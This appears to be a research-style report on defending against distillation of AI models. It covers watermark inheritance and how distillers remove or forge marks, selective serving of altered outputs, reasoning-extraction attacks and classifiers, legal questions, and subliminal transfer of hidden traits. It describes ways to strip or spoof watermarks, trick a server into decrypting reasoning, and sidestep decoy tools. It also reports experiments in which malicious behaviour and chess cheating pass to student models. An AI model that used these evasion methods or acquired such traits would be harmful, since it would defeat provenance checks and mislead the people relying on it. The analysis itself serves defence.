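| Ordinary paraphrase | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 32 hours |
| Paraphrase avoiding green tokens | 0.74 | 2.94 | 37 hours |
| Bias subtracted from logits | 0.01 | 4.02 | 4 hours |

Paraphrasing that targeted the green tokens removed the mark but also destroyed most of the benefit of distillation. Newer paraphrasing models would probably do less damage. *Vaporizer* (2026) compared attacks on recent watermarks and found that neural paraphrasing was the most effective way to remove a mark while keeping the text usable. It tested texts, not student models, but a student can't inherit a mark that is no longer in its training data.

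Subtracting the bias looks like the best choice for the distiller, but it may not remove the mark as thoroughly as Pan and colleagues say. For this watermark, their p-value after subtraction was 0.10 with 10,000 tokens, 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000. If the trend continued, a provider would find the mark by collecting more text. The correction is also part of the software that generates the text, so it doesn't protect a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone who ran the student without it would see the full inherited mark.

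Pan and colleagues also found that a distiller who copies from several providers may not need to remove their marks. A student trained on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one marked with a green list and the other with SynthID-Text, showed both marks less clearly. The p-value for the green list rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹, and for SynthID-Text from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Detection became harder as the number of teachers grew, while the student's performance held steady.

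The distiller may also be able to start with outputs that have a weaker mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably produce the watermark if the customer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings.

#### Does later training wash it out?

The evidence is mixed on whether a mark survives further training. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a marked student a second time, on human-written conversations, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the trace was weaker but still clear. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that further fine-tuning on ordinary web text removed the marks its students had learned.

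Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Gu and colleagues tested passages of about 200 tokens one at a time, to see whether the student still wrote recognisably marked text. Sander and colleagues pooled many more predictions from the weights, which can reveal a bias too faint to detect in a single passage.

Reinforcement learning may weaken a mark less than fine-tuning does, since it doesn't train the student to imitate new unmarked text. *SLIM* (2026) gives some support for this, though for a different kind of mark, which a data owner plants in a few training documents. Two forms of fine-tuning weakened that mark but left it detectable, while reinforcement learning from human preferences left it almost unchanged. A developer of reasoning models would probably use much more reinforcement learning than that, and the effect on a green-list mark could differ.

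A distiller also has trouble knowing when to stop trying to remove a mark. *MarkTune* (2025), a study of watermarks built into a model's weights, points out that someone without the key can't directly check whether the mark is gone. The distiller can repeat the before-and-after comparison, but the provider may have a more sensitive test. *MarkTune* also found that a student the same size as its teacher kept most of the signal, with the detection rate falling only from 98% to 92%.

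### Forging a mark

An attacker can also use inheritance to imitate someone else's watermark. Gu and colleagues added a green-list mark to Llama 2-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They collected its marked answers, discarded the refusals and fine-tuned another model, Alpaca-7B, on the rest. On a standard test, the original gave no harmful answers, while the imitation answered 71% of the questions harmfully. The median p-value for the watermark in those harmful answers was 0.002, so someone using a detector could easily have attributed them to the safe model.

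*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) made the forgery more flexible. It trains a student on the victim's text, extracts the watermark's bias by comparing the student's logits before and after training, and adds that bias to the logits of a model that never saw the victim's text. A single setting controls the strength. The method worked against both green-list and tournament watermarks without access to the key or the victim's logits. The extraction step comes from Pan and colleagues' removal method, with the sign reversed. *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (2025) also uses one framework for both removal and forgery.

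One cruder way to forge a mark is to change a few words of a genuine marked passage so that its meaning reverses but most of the green tokens remain. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) compares the options and describes learned forgery as the most practical, because the attacker doesn't have to query the original model for each new text.

Forgery mainly threatens claims about who wrote a text, and Gu and colleagues conclude that watermarks shouldn't be used to blame a particular model. But it could also affect claims about copying. Someone could try to incriminate a developer by publishing text with a forgery of another company's mark and waiting for the developer's web crawler to collect it. The published experiments don't test this, and it would take a lot of text to leave a clear trace.

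### What a positive test proves

The test assumes that the student's choice of words is independent of the provider's key. A very low p-value is good reason to reject that assumption. If the provider fixed the key in advance and removed duplicate tokens, the most plausible explanation is that the student trained on text with that mark. The p-value is not evidence about who sent the prompts, whether they broke any terms of service, or how much the text improved the student.

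Marked text can reach a training set in many ways that don't involve fraudulent accounts. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person could carry it if Claude only translated or tidied the text. Such text ends up on the web, where other developers collect it. Paid annotators may submit chatbot answers as their own work. A developer may buy logged conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. A developer may also train on the outputs of a model that was itself trained on marked text, and those outputs can pass on some of the mark's bias.

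The strength of a trace offers some guidance, since scattered marked pages in a web crawl would presumably leave a fainter trace than millions of transcripts in a fine-tuning set. But all the experiments above used the marked data for fine-tuning, so they don't show how faint a trace from a web crawl would be. A provider also can't infer the amount of copying from the p-value alone, because the p-value depends on much more than the share of marked text. In the 2024 experiments, raising the learning rate tenfold changed it from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸ with the same data.

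A provider could narrow down the source by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects. Ordinary customers' text on the web would carry a different mark, so a positive test for the separate key would connect the student to the suspected accounts. The provider could also compare how the student behaves on a suspected account's saved transcripts with how it behaves on other marked text. A much stronger trace on the transcripts would suggest that the student had trained on them in particular.

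Even this would connect the student to the text that an account received, not to the person who requested it. The proxy networks that Anthropic describes serve many customers through the same accounts, and any customer, or the network itself, could have sold the transcripts. The provider would still need account evidence, such as payment records and IP addresses, to show that a particular developer queried the model illicitly. Most of the exchanges in Anthropic's September count also took place before it announced its watermark in August, so those transcripts may carry no mark.

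A negative result proves even less, because the distiller may have paraphrased the text, mixed outputs from several teachers or used too little marked text for the test to detect.

Outsiders must also be able to check a positive result. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys because wider access would help people remove or imitate the marks. An accused developer would have to trust the provider's calculation or persuade the provider to show the key to a neutral examiner. The provider could make that examination more convincing by giving the examiner the key before the suspect model came out, so that it couldn't choose a key afterwards to fit the model.

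## Who receives altered outputs in practice?

A provider can put a mild watermark in everyone's text, but altering text to weaken a student model usually lowers its quality for readers more, so there is good reason to send such text only to distillers, a practice called selective serving. The provider's software scores each account or request for signs of distillation and sends altered text only when the score passes a threshold. If the software misses a distiller, the distiller gets unaltered training data, and if it flags an honest customer by mistake, that customer gets worse text.

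### Signs of a distiller

Some signals concern how an account behaves. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest comparing the price of a subscription with how heavily the account uses it, and watching for new accounts that go straight to their usage limits. CyberInsider, a security news site, lists others from the advisory, including automated activity around the clock and shared accounts used from several internet addresses. Honest customers can do all of these things. A start-up testing a product may hit its limit on the first day, and a company's automated software tests may run all night.

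Other signals come from what the account asks for. Anthropic has trained classifiers to spot requests meant to extract Claude's reasoning. Alibaba's method of adding the same instruction to every request is easy to recognise once someone has found the instruction. Requests for grading are harder to judge, because a single request may look the same whether it comes from a researcher or a distiller. The Frontier Model Forum notes that researchers increasingly use strong models to grade the outputs of other models, and that a distiller can do the same and ask for a full explanation of each grade.

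Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. If an account appears to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the customer doesn't provide it. An honest customer who gets this demand at least learns of the suspicion and can respond to it.

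### How distillers blend in

The most obvious signal is volume, but a distiller can divide its traffic among many accounts. On the busiest day that Anthropic reports for Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, or about 850 per account, which a limit on daily use might catch. Xiaomi's requests averaged about 13 per account per day. Moonshot spread the customer requests it passed to Claude over 5,380 accounts, so they averaged fewer than six per account per day, which a programmer could easily exceed in a morning.

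Moonshot's requests also came from customers doing real work, so their content would look natural. One came from an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company. If Anthropic had altered its replies to the accounts that sent these requests, the engineer would have received the altered text.

Resellers make it hard to tell who is using an account. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators that automatically hide their users' metadata, and teams of developers who share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, distillers also send their requests through central routing systems and automatically strip identifying details. A provider may mistake thousands of small customers, only some of whom are distilling, for one large customer.

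Banning one group of accounts may just move the traffic to another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account's behaviour could reflect several companies' projects. Proxy services also often use stolen access keys, so a provider that altered all responses to requests made with a stolen key could harm the business that owns the key.

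Bought transcripts are the hardest case, because the distiller gets the text only after the provider has served it to someone else. According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The proxy's customers could generate training data for MiniMax just by using the service. A provider could alter everything it sends to a known proxy, but all of the proxy's customers would then get worse text.

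### How many honest customers would be flagged?

Distillers are a small minority, so even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers (about the number in Anthropic's February accusation), and its detector catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 distillers' accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest.

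The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags.

| False-positive rate | Distillers' accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21,600 | about 100,000 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 21,600 | about 10,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 21,600 | about 1,000 | 4% |

A second test with the same error rates helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The provider would then flag about 19,400 distillers' accounts and only about ten innocent ones. Real signals are unlikely to be independent, though. An AI researcher who runs automated evaluations overnight from several machines could trigger the tests for volume, timing and location together.

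The rate of 0.1% matches an upper limit that Anthropic reported in October for its extraction classifiers, but that limit may apply to single requests rather than accounts. If so, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month has up to a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A provider that switched an account to altered text after one alarm would soon be altering text for many of its heaviest honest users. If it waited for five alarms in a month, the chance of wrongly switching this customer would fall to about 0.4%, but distillers would get more unaltered text before the provider acted.

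These classifiers also detect only attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and selective serving requires broader detection than that. A distiller who collects ordinary answers to programming questions makes no such attempt, so even an accurate classifier may miss them.

### What providers have deployed

The most direct public evidence of a measure to alter training data comes from source code that Anthropic published by accident. On 31 March 2026, it released a version of Claude Code, its programming agent, with a file that exposed the code in readable form. alex000kim, a developer who examined the code that day, found a setting called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When the setting was active, Claude Code added a field to its requests that signaled Anthropic's server to insert fake tool definitions.

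A tool definition describes a command an agent can use, such as one that opens a file or runs a test. The server would add definitions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model would get data contaminated by these decoys, and that model might learn to call tools its users don't have. The published account doesn't include an experiment measuring this effect.

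The program asked for fake tools only if four conditions held:

- The developers had included the feature when they built that copy of the program.
- The user had started Claude Code from the command line.
- The request was going directly to Anthropic, not through another cloud company.
- A switch that Anthropic controlled remotely was on.

The code doesn't show how often that switch was on, or for whom. The first three conditions don't depend on whether a customer looks like a distiller. The code is therefore good evidence that Anthropic built a way to contaminate recorded traffic, but weak evidence that it served altered text to suspected distillers.

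A distiller could also avoid it easily by deleting the field before the request reached Anthropic, using another route or changing a setting on its own computer. alex000kim estimated that a serious distiller could find a way around it after about an hour with the source. The same code contained a second measure that replaced text written between tool calls with summaries, but only for Anthropic's own staff. It also let the server check that a request came from a genuine copy of Claude Code, which could help Anthropic detect other programs using the same accounts.

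#### Anthropic's October results

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this is the drop in reasoning tokens extracted. The figure doesn't show how many finished answers distillers still collected.

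*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic returns to software customers in encrypted blocks. Customers send these blocks back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers had learned to edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt a block and print its contents.

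Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains how the company closed this route. The server now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. The check began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 it applies to every account. On several models, only the account that produced a block, or one linked to it, can use that block, so a distiller can no longer move its saved blocks to a new account after a ban.

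The second layer consists of classifiers that check for extraction attempts in two stages. They have blocked, for example, requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside special tags. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that make them, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

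Blocking and hiding appear to account for the reported gains. None of the measures above involves sending a distiller deliberately misleading text. The closest is 许's unexplained reference to classifiers that "repair" extraction attempts, which might mean rewriting a reply that has begun to reveal reasoning. The measurement also suggests blocking and hiding, because a lower count of extracted reasoning tokens means that less reasoning got out, not that it became less useful. If Anthropic had sent convincing but harmful traces, the count would presumably still have included them.

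Anthropic may have other measures it doesn't disclose, perhaps including the output safeguards it was developing in February. A covert defence works best if distillers don't know to look for it. But in its publications, Anthropic hasn't attributed any of the reduction to altered outputs.

The reduction also doesn't mean that rival models will improve 90% to 99% more slowly. In a test by Anthropic, student models trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while those trained on summaries still solved 71.8%. Distillers can also switch to other models. According to Anthropic, when Claude Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those were less well protected.

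Anthropic says the defences cost it meaningful revenue because it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. If a provider covertly degraded outputs instead, the distiller would keep paying until it noticed, and so would any honest customer flagged by mistake.

#### OpenAI and Google

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes OpenAI's approach as a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's software scans the text that a model sends to outside tools because a distiller may try to extract the model's reasoning that way. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's server drops the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic's server returns an error in the same situation unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning.

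OpenAI tested these defences with its own attacks. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief. The brief also says OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. These measures also block or hide text. OpenAI's tests checked only whether an attack extracted reasoning, not how well a student model learns from what it receives.

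There is less evidence about Google. Anthropic mentions that Google published a threat tracker on distillation earlier in 2026, but tracking these attacks doesn't establish whether Google alters Gemini's replies to suspected attackers.

### The advice to "subtly alter responses"

The American government has publicly recommended serving altered outputs only to selected users. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

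| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models at programming and customer service |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model |
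| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4 at programming and agent tasks |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and also used Claude Opus |

Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to TNW's request for comment.

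Some of the twelve teacher models listed in the advisory's allegation against DeepSeek came out too late to have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. They include Claude 3.7, released that February, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, and GPT-5, released in August. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, are also too late for the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, since it updated both R1 and V3 during 2025. In that case, the list isn't evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1, the model that first made it famous. Oddly, the list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download.

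These problems don't affect the advisory's recommendations, which include better detection and more sharing of information between companies. The agencies also tell providers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that distillers gain less from them. TNW reports that the advisory suggests doing this without telling the suspects, but informing legitimate researchers. CyberInsider describes a later passage that recommends degrading responses for "high-confidence" distillation activity. That condition is stricter than suspicion, and in the example above it could reduce the number of innocent accounts receiving worse text from around 10,000 to around ten.

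#### Distillers test for altered text

The agencies also report that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The quality checks might mean that some providers already alter outputs, but a distiller buying access from a reseller would want them anyway, because the reseller could pass off a cheaper model as Claude.

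Selective serving makes such checks easier because the distiller can send the same problems with known answers through a heavily used account and a fresh one, then compare the scores. If the provider has lowered accuracy on the heavily used account from 90% to 80%, about 200 problems per account give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 90% to 89% would take nearly 15,000 problems per account, which is still very few for a campaign of millions of exchanges.

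This comparison would miss alterations that leave the answers correct, such as deletions from the reasoning. To detect these, the distiller would have to compare the text itself or train a small student on samples from each account. A provider could also delay the alterations or apply them to only some replies, but either choice would leave the distiller with more unaltered text.

### What a wrongly flagged customer loses

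A customer who gets an error message knows that something went wrong and can complain, change the request or buy from another company. Blocking requests openly can still be unfair. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that Anthropic's system can block legitimate requests and charge for them without answering them. Preserved thinking also makes work for honest developers whose software shortens or edits old messages during a conversation, but Anthropic's page describes what changed and how to adapt.

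A customer whose outputs are covertly altered pays the full price and may rely on the result. TNW makes this objection to the advisory, noting that a wrongly flagged customer would have no way to know the answers were worse. Since models make mistakes anyway, a deliberate error looks like an ordinary one. The customer may rewrite a good prompt, buy a more expensive model or put a faulty program into service.

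The harm depends on the technique. If a provider removes some of the reasoning but leaves the answer correct, the customer mainly loses a way to check it. Methods that lower accuracy do more damage. Suppose the 10,000 innocent accounts in the earlier example each send 1,000 requests a month, and the alterations lower accuracy from 90% to 81%, the most that Javaheri and colleagues thought a provider might tolerate. Customers would then receive 900,000 extra wrong answers a month.

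### Contract and consumer law

A provider's legal position is strongest against the distiller. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that current law would support a trade-secret claim over distillation, but thinks that using false identities or other means to get around access limits could support a claim under American computer-fraud law. A distiller who lied to get access would also have trouble complaining about the quality of the outputs. But an honest customer flagged by mistake has broken no promise, and the provider cannot use the distiller's misconduct as a defence against that customer's claim.

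A provider's contract with business customers could include a clause that lets it alter outputs when it suspects distillation. Without such a clause, a customer who paid for a named model and received deliberately worse text could argue that the provider hadn't delivered what it sold. A general warning that models make mistakes probably wouldn't defeat that argument, since these errors would be intentional. American contract law also generally requires a company to act in good faith when it uses the discretion its contract gives it.

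Consumer law is harder to reconcile with secrecy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their choices. It can also treat a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Customers can't avoid an alteration they don't know about. The provider could argue that stopping distillation has benefits, but it would need evidence that altering outputs achieves more than a ban or an error message. The agencies' advisory doesn't exempt companies from these rules.

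In the European Union, a digital service sold to consumers must match its contract and meet their reasonable expectations. A company may change the service beyond what is needed to maintain that standard only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change and the company clearly informs the consumer. If altering the replies to one account counts as such a change, doing so secretly would probably break this rule.

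A provider could disclose the practice in general terms without notifying each customer it suspects. Its terms might say it may shorten or reword reasoning when it detects signs of distillation, but will not knowingly change a correct answer. A distiller would learn that the defence exists, but not which replies it affects. Planting wrong answers would be much harder to justify even with such a notice, because the provider would be charging for information it knew to be false. If a wrongly flagged customer relied on a false answer about a drug dose or an electrical installation, the provider could also face claims for negligence or fraud.

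## Can hidden traits pass from one model to another through training text?

A student model can acquire a preference, a bad habit or even a backdoor from text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. The faint bias that a student inherits from a watermark is a minor example. The effect is strongest when teacher and student began as copies of the same base model (the model a developer starts fine-tuning from). A company that distils a foreign rival's model usually trains its own base model, so subliminal learning would usually affect theaforementioned company's model only if traits can pass between unrelated models. Ordinary prose carries traits between unrelated models much better than lists of numbers, which carry them poorly, if at all.

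### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that users normally don't see) telling it that it loved owls. Then they asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, GPT-4.1 nano, on about 10,000 of the lists, without the instruction about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

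Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal didn't change in this way, so the preference must have come from the numbers. A model that only read the lists in its prompt didn't pick it up either. Shuffling the numbers across all the replies sharply reduced the effect, which suggests that their order or context mattered more than how often each appeared.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. The student trained on the filtered lists still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while control students stayed below 1%. Filtering failed in both experiments because no single list contained anything a filter could recognise.

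The effect disappeared when the student came from a different base model. For example, a Qwen model trained on GPT-4.1 nano's numbers did not develop a preference for owls. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, but an OpenAI developer told the researchers that these two models share a starting point.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the pattern. Its main idea fits in two lines of algebra. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and that acquiring a trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For any training prompt, let J be the table of rates at which the model's outputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

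Δ = η JᵀJδ

and the inner product of the two shifts is

⟨δ, Δ⟩ = η ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, unless the trait has no effect on the outputs used for training.

Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's weight change, δ, is (2, 1). If an output changes at the rates (1, −3) with respect to those weights, it changes by 2 − 3 = −1 in the teacher. Training the student to copy this fall moves its weights in the direction (−1, 3). The first weight moves away from the teacher's, but the inner product with δ is −2 + 3 = 1, which is positive, so the student still moves towards the teacher overall.

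A student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's has a different table of rates, so the squared length no longer appears and the inner product can be positive or negative. If the student also has a different number of weights, the two shifts can't be compared.

The theorem covers one tiny training step on the teacher's full outputs. In practice, students train for thousands of steps, usually on only the sampled tokens. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect transfer between copies of a model, but it doesn't predict how much will transfer or rule out transfer between unrelated models.

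### What carries the trait

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", which are tokens at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the student's training mostly eliminated the transfer of traits. Paraphrasing the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

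Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing a model to love an animal acts much like adding a steering vector to its internal state. A student trained on the teacher's numbers learned a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid the student's change along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. The preference didn't transfer for animals, including raccoons and frogs, for which such a vector had no effect on the original model.

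This may also explain why traits fail to pass between different base models. Each model represents "cat" in its own way, so a love of cats affects the numbers it writes in a way specific to that model. Blank and colleagues found that a vector taken from an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same preference. Training an OLMo student on those numbers should therefore not teach it that vector.

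#### Does it depend on how the student is trained?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when the add-on's size, called its rank, was intermediate, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training. That fell to 20% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, and to 13% with no prompt. If these results held generally, a developer that trains all of a model's weights would have little to fear from the effect.

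Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this result came largely from Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate for every rank, which was far too low for the smallest add-ons. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times didn't have the same effect as adding new ones.

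That correction matters for distillation because the campaigns Anthropic describes collected millions of exchanges. At that scale, training all the weights does not protect the student from picking up hidden traits, at least when teacher and student share a base model.

### Skills and cheating

Loving owls is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether something more complicated could pass the same way. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, which it had done poorly before, then collected its answers to general instructions and removed anything about counting or spelling. A second copy trained on those answers improved from 27% to 44% accuracy at counting letters. In a version that trained only the attention layers, it reached 60%. A control copy trained on the original model's answers stayed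 at 27%.

Another experiment tested whether a willingness to cheat could pass to students. The teacher almost always tampered with the game when playing chess against a strong program. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model and at most 7% for students of honest teachers. In this experiment, the students received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step. A customer who sees only text gets much less information, so the 58% figure probably overstates how often a customer's model would cheat after training on the same number of lists.

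### When the student comes from another family

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the letter-counting test with a student from a different developer, Nvidia's Nemotron. It scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%. The student was able to learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 81%. However, Feng and colleagues found weak subliminal learning between different base models, and they note that Schrodi and colleagues had found the same.

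Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of students on number lists, using small open models from the Pythia family that differ in known ways, along with models from the OLMo family. The table shows how many students ended up more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical size of the increase among them. "Starting weights" means the random values a model has before any training.

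| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the last row, which represents 774 students, is well beyond chance. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, that number would rarely have exceeded 229. So a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. The effect between families is small, though, and the strongest results across different Pythia models often came from training so long that the student's general command of language suffered. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, with 160 million to about a billion weights.

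Swapping the teacher and student models could greatly change the size of the effect, because some models were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one. A failed transfer from one model family to another is therefore weak evidence about any other pair, or even about the same pair with the roles reversed.

Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred more consistently when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, but much of it seems to have depended on the probabilities of animal names. When the researchers removed those names from the calculation in one of these pairings, the transfer almost disappeared. A provider that sends only text doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

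### Ordinary prose crosses more easily

Distillers usually collect explanations, code and conversation rather than lists of numbers, and a teacher's traits can show in such text in many more ways. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained students on short answers to everyday instructions, written by a teacher with a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. They first removed every answer that mentioned the subject or that a model judge rated as favourable to it. Students from different model families than the teacher still acquired the preference. With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of relevant answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%. Students trained on answers from an unbiased teacher never named him.

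The researchers then tried to clean the data. One defence used a judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured. Another had a different model paraphrase every answer. The table gives the percentage of answers in which GPT-4.1 named the favoured subject after training on Gemma 3's text. For the baseline, the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

| Subject | Baseline | After the informed judge | After paraphrasing |
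|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

None of the eleven defences tested worked consistently. Paraphrasing clearly helped in some cases, and it worked better on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, where the Reagan preference fell from 78% to 24%, but it still left most of the preferences well above zero. The word-count filters and model judges caught little because they flagged at most 6% of the examples. The test had about 50 questions per subject, so a gap of a few points is not meaningful.

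This is probably not the same effect as in the owl experiment. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an online post about the method, says it "isn't strictly subliminal", because the text keeps loose associations with the subject. For example, an answer in the British dataset included "bin liners" in a list of party supplies. The judge caught that one, but thousands of fainter hints of tone and emphasis could add up. Any model trained on a wide range of text would recognise them, whatever its starting weights. Consistent with this explanation, open-ended prompts, which allow more variation in tone, transferred the preference much better than narrower ones, and the signal partly survived paraphrasing. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that people and model judges can often identify the preference by reading the data.

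The distinction matters little in practice to a distiller. Someone who knows what to look for may detect the pattern across a whole dataset but still be unable to tell which examples to delete.

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) propose a general theory of how such hints accumulate. Under this theory, nearly every training example pushes a model slightly towards or away from any given behaviour, even one unrelated to the example. One push is too small to matter, but thousands in the same direction can change the model. Their experiments used existing preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Just by choosing which pairs to keep, they produced models that favoured a particular animal, took on the persona of an evil ruler or replied in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish.

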